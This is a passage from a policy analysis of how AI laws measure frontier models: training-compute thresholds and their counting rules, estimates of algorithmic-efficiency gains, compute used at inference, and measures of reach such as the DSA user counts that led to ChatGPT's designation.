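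Synthetic data usually accounts for a smaller share of training compute. Generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI describes as a relatively extreme case. But it is hard to define what counts as generating synthetic data. Kimi K2's developers had models create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and developers also use models to filter and improve existing data. Reward models can also take a lot of compute, since a company may generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

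Both laws count reinforcement learning for reasoning toward total training compute, but a simple sum gives each of its operations the same weight as one in pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% with about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Epoch AI also cites OpenAI's o1, which scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions against 48% for GPT-4o, probably with less than 10% extra training compute. That comparison is weaker evidence because part of the gain came from using more compute on each answer, and it is uncertain whether o1 was built on GPT-4o.

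Nobody knows the right weights for combining different kinds of training compute into one total, and the weights may depend on how good the original model is. Epoch AI concludes that periodic changes to a threshold would be enough if the only change were more efficient pre-training, but probably not while the training process itself keeps changing. For monitoring, a better approach is to record compute separately for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any teacher model. A regulator can then add up the figures under the present rule, and recalculate earlier years when the rule changes. With only a single total, it couldn't distinguish a real change in training from a change in how compute is counted.

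### Models built on other models

When a developer continues training its own model, the extra compute is added to the earlier total under both laws. How to count compute is a harder question when one company modifies another's model.

The European Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold indicates when a modification is likely to change the model significantly. The Commission made it a proportion because training a larger model on a given amount of new data takes more compute. If the original posed systemic risk, the modified model presumably does too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. Few modifications met this threshold when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, and it described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

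For very large models, a modification must use a lot of compute to meet the one-third test. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use 1.5 × 10^25 to modify it without meeting the test, even though that is more than the whole threshold for systemic risk. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the test becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification would be well above it. Companies that build on a model therefore take on duties at a lower level of compute when the original developer keeps its training compute secret.

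SB 53 has no such fraction. One provision adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, which suggests that a company could cross 10^26 operations by lightly fine-tuning another company's frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which makes it more likely that a small company wouldn't inherit the original developer's total, though the text leaves some doubt. *SB 1047*, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was clearer. Under that bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced another covered model.

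### How accurate the figure has to be

EU providers may estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If they expect to cross 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the European Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they reached it. If they expect to stay below that threshold, they must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life.

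The margin is reasonable for a forecast but wide enough to matter at the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 may have a true total from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The difference between 40% and 45% utilisation, which decided the earlier example, is only 12.5%. SB 53 specifies neither a margin nor a method. It covers developers who have started training and intend to pass 10^26, so a forecast can also determine who has duties in California.

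The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology changes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) refers to guidelines issued in 2026, but dates them to 28 April in one place and 18 July in another. The July date may be a mistake for 18 July 2025, when the Commission issued the original guidelines. Mayer Brown gives the same 10^23 criterion and mentions no change to the counting rules.

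The 10^25 threshold is under more pressure. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed reviewing it among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

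### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the size of the model and its training data, as the developer would, or by assuming a utilisation rate if the developer publishes only the hardware used. For example, OpenAI wrote that an image model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI guessed the number format from the date and the company, assumed 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

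If neither set of details is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, its researchers fit a curve relating compute to score across many models with known compute, then find the compute that matches the model's score. They check the result against anything they know about the company's chips. The method assumes that the developer trained its model about as efficiently as the others were trained, so Epoch AI tries to compare models built with similar methods. A developer that found a way to train with much less compute would appear to have used more than it did. Epoch AI therefore warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores. For the same reason, a regulator shouldn't use them to measure algorithmic efficiency.

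Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table applies those intervals to the American threshold.

| Epoch AI's label | Range around the estimate | Whole range below 10^26 if the estimate is under | Whole range above 10^26 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower or higher | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
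| Likely | 10 times lower or higher | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | About 31 times lower or higher | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

A model with a "confident" estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could still be above 10^26. GPT-4's estimate is labelled "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. If the central figure is about 2 × 10^25, the range would run from roughly 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. This range may overstate the uncertainty about compute, because the label reflects whichever is least certain of the compute, parameter and data values. Epoch AI's *AI Models* states that some entries depend on leaked information or on statements as vague as "months" of training.

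Epoch AI also counts training compute differently from the EU. It includes pre-training and post-training but leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU includes when the data is private. An outside estimate could therefore differ from a developer's figure because of the counting rules, even if neither side made an error or was dishonest.

Outside estimates are still useful for tracking trends, as long as the method stays the same and the errors don't all grow in one direction. They are less reliable for counting covered models. In 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Epoch AI also expects its counts to miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because companies are less likely to document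 smaller models publicly. A regulator relying on such a count could underestimate how many ordinary models a fixed threshold had begun to cover.

### How much companies disclose

The leading companies now publish very little of the information needed for either formula. Stanford HAI, using a snapshot of Epoch AI's data from 12 February 2026, found that several of the most resource-intensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no public figure for parameters, training data or training time. In comparing American and Chinese models, it also noted that developers of recent American models have not directly reported their training compute.

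Secrecy about compute is also widespread beyond the largest companies. Stanford University (2025) described the entire industry as opaque about training compute when presenting the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public.

The American compute thresholds give the public little information about how much compute a model used. Under SB 53, a developer's transparency report must include a new model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but not its training compute. A reader can infer from the report that the developer considers the model to be above 10^26 FLOP, but can't tell whether it used 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times as much. Nor can a reader tell from the absence of a report whether a model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 9 × 10^23.

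## Measuring algorithmic efficiency

A regulator can express algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor, g, by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. If g is 3, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute, and the year after with a ninth. An ability that once took T operations to reach therefore takes, after t years, only about

T / g^t

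In the American states, the threshold T is 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how three values of g from published research affect it.

| g | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^26 FLOP model | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | Just under 7 months |

If g is 3, the later model would still be slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but if g is 60, it would be below even the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

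Researchers often give a halving time instead of a yearly factor, g. If the compute needed halves every h months, g is 2^(12/h), so for a halving time of nine months, g is about 2.5.

### Three ways to estimate g

The best-known estimate comes from fitting an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their equation extends the scaling laws that relate a model's error to its size and training data:

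L = E + A / (q_P × P)^α + B / (q_D × D)^β

L is the error in predicting text, and P and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two q terms describe how much use a model gets from each parameter and each token. If q_D doubles, a developer can get the same benefit from half the data. The researchers assumed that both q terms grow exponentially with time and found the growth rates that best fitted the evaluations. From these rates, they estimated that the compute needed for a given error had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This corresponds to a g of 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

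Prediction error doesn't directly measure the abilities that worry legislators, but few tests of those abilities stay useful long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by combining many tests into one scale of capability. It treats a model's score as the sum of two parts, one that rises with the logarithm of training compute and another that reflects the quality of the methods. It estimates the slope of the first part from models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way.

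The result is very sensitive to that slope. If ten times more compute adds 10 points to a score and better methods add 8 points in a year, g is 10^(8/10), or about 6. If ten times more compute adds only 5 points, the same 8-point improvement gives a g of about 40.

A simpler method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast the lowest training compute among them fell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with a published capability index for models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute.

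With so few models on each line, a single pair can give an absurd estimate of g. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain to a full year would put g at 5^12, or about 244 million.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can control what differs between two models, which they can't do with models that companies have already released. They can train small models with and without a particular innovation and measure how much compute it saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses this method to break progress down by innovation. But its experiments were limited to tiny models, trained with at most 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

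### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains range from 3 to 60 times a year. These are the main estimates, with the ranges given in the original sources or later reviews.

| Source | What it measured | g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, after an update of the data |
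| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, by several methods | 6 to 20 | 2 to 400 across the methods |
| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 for the next year |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 | None |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement of all the evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 |

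Some of the spread between estimates probably reflects real change over time. The lowest fitted estimate uses data that ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and leaves out everything developers do after pre-training. MIRI's data begins in 2023 and includes post-training.

The choice of models also affects the estimate. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to the whole field, while MIRI followed only the most efficient model at each level and then combined the slopes for different levels into one figure. The median slope gives 16 per year, and an average using the researcher's own weights gives 60, so the method of combining the slopes changes the result nearly fourfold. One reader commenting on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the full version of the analysis, thought 16 to 26 was reasonable, if slightly high, for the compute needed to reach a given test score,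 but an overestimate of real progress.

Better data also accounts for a lot. Epoch AI points out that a g of 10 over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a millionfold improvement, although the two models' designs are not very different. It suggests that much of the gain came from filtered and synthetic data, including the output of larger models. Whether to count this in g depends on the purpose of the figure. A historian of algorithms would leave it out, but a regulator monitoring coverage should include it, because a distilled model's official total omits its teacher's compute and the model can be just as dangerous.

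The figure of 3 looks too low for that purpose, though it is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions an estimate of 6 but uses 3 in its calculations to be conservative. Assuming slow progress is conservative when forecasting how capable AI will become, but optimistic when estimating how long a compute threshold will last.

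The high figures are also suspect, since developers may tune models to do well on tests without making them equally good at other work. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who also led the 2024 study, now guesses a g of 10, but he calls the evidence shoddy and says his number might change from day to day. As a check, the essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and did much better on a test of general knowledge. The comparison implies a g of 2 to 5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A working range of 3 to 20 seems most defensible, which still leaves a regulator unsure whether a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute will take 10^25 or 2.5 × 10^23 in two years.

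### The hardest indicator for a regulator

A company's logs can show its training compute but not g, the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. To observe g directly, a researcher would have to train one model with last year's methods and another with this year's until both reached the same ability, then compare how much compute each used. Nobody does this at the scale of a frontier model, so every estimate relies on comparing models that differ in many other ways.

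Errors in compute estimates therefore cause errors in g. If two models a year apart reach the same score, and an outsider's compute estimate for one of them is three times too high, g will also be wrong by a factor of three. Even the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" can be off by that much. Comparing models further apart in time reduces the error in g by spreading it over more years, but the resulting estimate comes later and describes an older period.

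Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on the choice of test as much as on the compute. In image recognition, two researchers re-created 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential early system, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. A later analysis of the same field, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found a halving time of 9 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains one source of such differences. Early models can reach an easy target score with a moderate increase in compute, so later methods seem to save little. If the target is hard, early models might need an astronomical amount of compute or never reach it, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. The hard scores are the relevant ones for a law about catastrophic risk, but the estimates are least stable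 there.

There is also no single g for the whole industry. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. If the companies with the best methods also tend to train with the most compute, a statistical fit can attribute to compute gains that came from the methods, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI concedes that true progress might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated. Differences between companies also affect coverage directly. An average g of 5 could mean that every company improves at that rate, or that a single one has found a way to train a dangerous model far below the threshold.

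Measured efficiency gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. For the same result, the transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute at 10^15 FLOP and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a total saving of more than 20,000-fold from the transformer and later innovations. Most of this saving comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, and both save proportionally more compute in larger models.

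If that holds for newer methods, T / g^t exaggerates how far a threshold erodes. The formula applies the same g at every scale, but the saving from each innovation shrinks as a developer tries to reach the old ability with less compute. Measured progress would also slow if companies stopped building larger models, even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate. Training runs have grown very quickly, so part of the measured progress may come from the growing benefit of a few old ideas rather than from new ones. This is a serious qualification, but it comes from an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude and doesn't cover post-training. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which scale alone can't explain.

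Officials who watch only the companies with the most chips can miss important gains in efficiency, because many useful ideas take little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight modern chips. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. These figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, so they leave out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. Still, an important gain in efficiency could begin at a university that no AI law covers.

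A regulator can measure g the same way every year. It could keep a fixed set of tests, some of them unpublished so that developers can't train on the questions, and record the least training compute any model has used to reach each of several scores. It should also record the developer and training method, and publish results from more than one way of fitting the trend. Each estimate of g would still be uncertain by a large factor, but some of the errors would be similar from year to year, so a change in the trend would be more informative than the estimate itself.

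### Falling prices are a different quantity

The price of using AI is much easier to observe, and it has been falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a test of PhD-level science, on which OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

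These are the costs of running a model, and they do not directly measure how much compute went into training it. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when competition forces companies to accept smaller profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that prices for a fixed test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then looked only at open models, which limits the effect of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3-fold a year from better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a similar figure of 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It notes that this is close to the historical rate for pre-training, which it takes as a sign that efficiency in running models and efficiency in training them improve together.

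The price of an answer can fall even when the compute used to train the model rises. A developer can train a small model for much longer than would be economical if training were the only expense, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. By one estimate in the same paper, cutting the compute for each answer tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which would move the model further above the legal threshold. A regulator that used the 13-fold fall in price as g in the formula would wrongly conclude that the model was falling out of the law's scope.

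### Compute spent on answering

After training, a reasoning model uses extra compute to write out many intermediate steps before each answer. A user can also run the same model many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 5% chance of writing working attack software on each attempt, and the user can test whether it works, then 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. These attempts don't add to the model's training compute.

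Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none of their compute thresholds attaches any duty to compute used to run a model after training. The comparison leaves out the American states, but their definitions also count only compute used to train a model or later modify it. Ansari suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not experimental, but a difference of that size would take a model's training compute from the American threshold to a tenth of the European one.

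The EU could not easily fix this by reinterpreting the Act. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and Caputo argues that officials would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover the source of a reasoning model's abilities. If they did not, the Commission would have to designate such models one by one.

Adding the compute used to generate answers to the training total would not work well either. A model with 200 billion active parameters performs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. A hundred attempts at a hard problem, with 50,000 tokens each, would use 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a fifty-millionth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A popular service giving a billion ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens a day would pass that threshold in about eight months. The total would mostly reflect the model's popularity, and a dangerous use on the scale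 of those hundred attempts would barely change it. The compute available for one task matters more for judging ability than the total across all users.

Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a great deal of compute during inference, they may be feasible only in large data centres, which governments can monitor more easily. Monitoring these data centres helps less when a modest amount of compute is enough. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips.

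If testers let newer models think for longer than older ones, part of the apparent reduction in training compute is compute that has moved to the answering stage. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on certain science and mathematics tests. For a threshold based on training compute, that gain is real, because a developer can now reach the same score with less of the compute the law counts. But the model uses more compute each time it answers, which a single value of g doesn't show. A regulator could measure how much of the improvement depends on this extra compute by testing each model twice, once with a small fixed amount of compute per question and once with a very large amount.

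### More compute or better algorithms

The leading companies know far more about their own efficiency than outsiders do, but their public statements are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, which scored above the company's previous trend. The report attributed the score to more investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up the company's research, as the technology site iXBT reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. By late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting that kind of self-improvement for the recent leap in its models' abilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better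 AI* (Mathur, 2026).

The October report has more evidence. Google DeepMind tracks progress with an internal index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company also questioned 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people had to contribute to about 88% of changes. People also remained essential for choosing research directions and working out why training had gone wrong.

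A result that isn't significant doesn't show that nothing changed. The sample is also small, with 12 people from one company who have an interest in the answer. Google has a reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two accounts may also describe different periods, since Google has released several models in quick succession.

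Neither account gives a value for g. Test scores on an index rise with both better algorithms and more compute, and separating the two effects requires knowing how much compute went into each model. If compute explains most of Argon's improvement, models like it will be well above the legal thresholds and the law will cover them, but if better algorithms explain it, other developers may soon reach the same level while staying below those thresholds. Google could largely resolve this question by giving regulators the training compute of successive Gemini models alongside their scores on the index.

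## Measuring how widely a model is deployed

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million. If it has 1,000 users who each hold ten conversations a day, this would happen about once every hundred days. With 100 million such users, it would happen about a thousand times a day.

Harm can also grow with dependence. If many hospitals and banks rely on one model, a bad update affects all of them at once. Harm also depends on what the model is connected to. A chatbot can only mislead the person reading its answer, but a model with access to a payment system can act on its own mistakes. Ten companies that let a model move money may therefore matter more than ten million people who ask it for recipes, and counting users doesn't reveal this.

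The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, bases its strictest duties on reach, meaning how many people use a service. According to *DSA Recital 76*, a service used by a significant share of the population may pose risks with a disproportionate impact. Reach is a weaker guide for a law about weapons of mass destruction, because one capable user may be enough to cause the harm. Reach can fail completely as a guide when a developer uses a dangerous model only inside the company.

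### Six measures of reach

| Measure | What it captures | Who holds the data | Main distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | People in direct contact with a service | The company that runs the service | People with several devices may count more than once; people reached through another company's product may be missing |
| Registered business users | Spread among businesses | The developer and any company that resells the model | A sole trader and a bank each count as one; a reseller's customers may be hidden behind one account |
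| Revenue | Commercial scale | The company and its accountants | Free users bring in little or nothing; a developer and a reseller may both record the same sale |
| Tokens processed | Volume of work | Whoever runs the model | One automated program can outweigh thousands of people; models divide text into tokens differently |
| Compute spent serving users | Volume of work, weighted by the size of the model | The data-centre operator | Falls when a model becomes more efficient, even if people use it just as much |
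| Downloads of open-weight models | Interest from people who run their own copies | Sites that host the files | Automated systems download the same file repeatedly; one copy may serve millions of people or nobody |

Counting users and counting tokens can give very different pictures of the same market. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per question and answer, uses 10,000 tokens a day. A coding agent might use 10 million. Each counts as one user, but the agent uses as many tokens as a thousand such people. The number of people is the better indicator for a law about children or political persuasion, while the number of tokens is better for judging how much work businesses have handed over to a model.

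The compute spent serving users depends on the size of the model as well as the number of tokens it processes. If a developer switches from a model with 200 billion active parameters to one with 50 billion that does the same job, this compute falls by about three-quarters even if use stays the same. A regulator therefore needs the token count as well. The advantage of compute is that a data-centre operator can measure the total without relying on the developer.

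Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers and keep records for regulators. Such record-keeping is easier for training, which involves a few large customers running long jobs, than for everyday use, which involves huge numbers of small and often automated requests. Monitoring each request would also intrude on users' privacy. Reporting only monthly totals of chip-hours would avoid most of this, but the developer would still have to explain how many of those hours were used for training.

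Resale can make estimates of a model's use too high or too low. Suppose a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, and a software firm uses it to build a tutoring app for three million pupils. If all three companies report tokens, a regulator adding up their figures will count the same tokens three times. If only the developer reports customers, the three million pupils may appear as a single business. The regulator can avoid both errors by counting tokens only where the model runs and people only where they see its output.

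### Reach in the AI laws

Reach is one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act for designating a model that falls below the compute threshold. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu as of November 2025, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the European market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The annex gives no such figure for registered end users. The summer 2026 amendments did not change the related articles.

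Passing 10,000 business users doesn't by itself put a model in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes an overall assessment that considers the number of users alongside factors such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The threshold also measures availability more than use. A firm that opened an account but never used it could count towards the 10,000, while an app company that passes the model on to millions of people would count only once.

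The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, defines users more precisely than the AI Act does. Its annex, as reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm, refers to *active* business users and *active* end users and sets out a method for counting them. Annex XIII of the AI Act has no counting method, so two developers could honestly report very different numbers.

The American states' revenue threshold of 500 million dollars is a rougher measure of how widely a model is used. A company could exceed it with about 2.1 million subscribers paying 20 dollars a month, or with 500 businesses each paying just over a million dollars a year. A free service with 100 million users might not exceed it. Because the laws count the revenue of affiliates, a car manufacturer's AI subsidiary could be above the threshold before its model had any customers.

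Revenue also becomes a worse guide to reach as prices fall. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, a company with constant revenue could be doing 13 times as much work for its customers after a year. Revenue is also ambiguous when a developer sells through partners. If customers pay a cloud company 600 million dollars for access to a model and the developer receives 450 million, whether the developer meets the threshold may depend on which figure it records as its own revenue. The threshold also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose model became popular in January might not face the heavier duties until the following January.

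Revenue has the advantage that companies already calculate it for tax and accounting, often with outside auditors. But it shouldn't be the only evidence of how many people a model affects.

### How the Digital Services Act counts users

The DSA offers the best precedent for a legal threshold based on users. A platform or search engine qualifies as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services must publish their figure at least every six months, averaged over the previous six. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains whom to include, although the guidance isn't binding:

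- A platform counts everyone who sees content on its interface or supplies content, including people who never register, click or buy anything.
- A search engine counts only people who submit a query and see the results. Owners of the websites it indexes don't count.
- A person who uses several devices should count once where possible, but the law gives companies no permission to track people for this purpose.
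- Companies may leave out bots if they have the technical means to identify them.
- People who come across a platform's content incidentally, through another service's links or search results, don't count.

Companies have to estimate some of their usage figures. Husovec's *The DSA's Scope Briefly Explained* (2023) describes how DuckDuckGo used a survey to work out how many devices each person had, while Wikipedia relied on existing estimates. Google gave separate figures for signed-in and signed-out users. Garot's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* explains that the shortest visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service.

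Some companies published almost nothing. According to *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon disclosed in February 2023 only that its store had more than 45 million recipients. That is enough to decide whether the stricter rules apply, but not to tell whether the store's reach was growing. Husovec argues that companies should publish the actual number and how they calculated it.

The six-month average also lags behind the current number of users when a service is growing fast. If a service's users double every six months, it has about 59 million users in the latest month when its average reaches 45 million. Averaging is sensible for deciding legal duties, because it prevents one unusual month from changing a company's status. For monitoring, the regulator should also ask for the figure for each of the six months.

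### Disputes over the count

Zalando, a German online shop, sells its own goods and lets other businesses sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of its more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando argued for about 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains. When Zalando and another business sold the same product, the page looked the same for both, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as the size. Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could assume that they all had.

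Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* dates the company's appeal to 13 November 2025. Zalando had also complained that the definition was so vague that one company could overestimate its number of users and another could underestimate it. Garot reports that the General Court saw no problem with overestimates, because designation depends only on whether a service passes the threshold, but held that underestimates would undermine the law.

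The exact number matters more for the annual fee that very large services pay for their supervision, because the fee rises with the number of users. The Commission set the 2023 fees using a common method based on data from outside companies. Meta and TikTok challenged it, and the General Court annulled the fee decisions a week after the Zalando judgment. The court accepted the use of outside data, but held that the Commission should have adopted the method in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, instead of attaching it to individual fee decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that the old decisions remain in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. The Commission has appealed, so that period won't start while the appeals continue.

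A binding method may take some time. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had made it a lower priority. This is a poor example for AI regulators. Monitoring is more like setting the fee than deciding the designation, because a regulator tracking growth needs figures it can compare between companies and over time. An overestimate that doesn't change a company's legal status could still look like a sudden rise in reach.

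### What the rule covers in ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes a DSA figure only for ChatGPT search, which looks up information on the web. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million monthly users as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. Euronews (2025) reported that the average had reached 120.4 million by September 2025. But it was still uncertain whether the rules for search engines applied to a chatbot, and Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* called ChatGPT's inclusion hypothetical.

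The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* bases the decision on user numbers that the services themselves declared. ChatGPT search had 159.1 million users for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors, mental health, elections and public security. That deadline is about 15 months after OpenAI first reported a number above the designation threshold. The count rose to 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

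All these figures exclude people who use ChatGPT without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes search users as only part of ChatGPT's European user base. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and the designation doesn't seem to separate its functions, whereas Snapchat's designation covered its social network but not its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess risks from ordinary chat as a "related system", but this remains unsettled.

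Changes to the product can also change the count. If OpenAI made ChatGPT search the web more often, more existing users would count as search users, and the figure would rise even if no one new joined. This may explain some of the growth since 2024. OpenAI warns against using its figure for anything except compliance with the DSA, which is good advice for anyone monitoring AI models.

User counts under the DSA are for services, whereas AI laws regulate models and their developers. ChatGPT offers several models, some of which people also use through other companies' products. Microsoft reported 107 million European users of its search engine Bing in 2023, when Bing's new chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. Husovec thought the DSA could treat such a chatbot as a feature of Bing, in which case the chatbot's users would count towards Microsoft's total and not OpenAI's.

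### When users come through other companies

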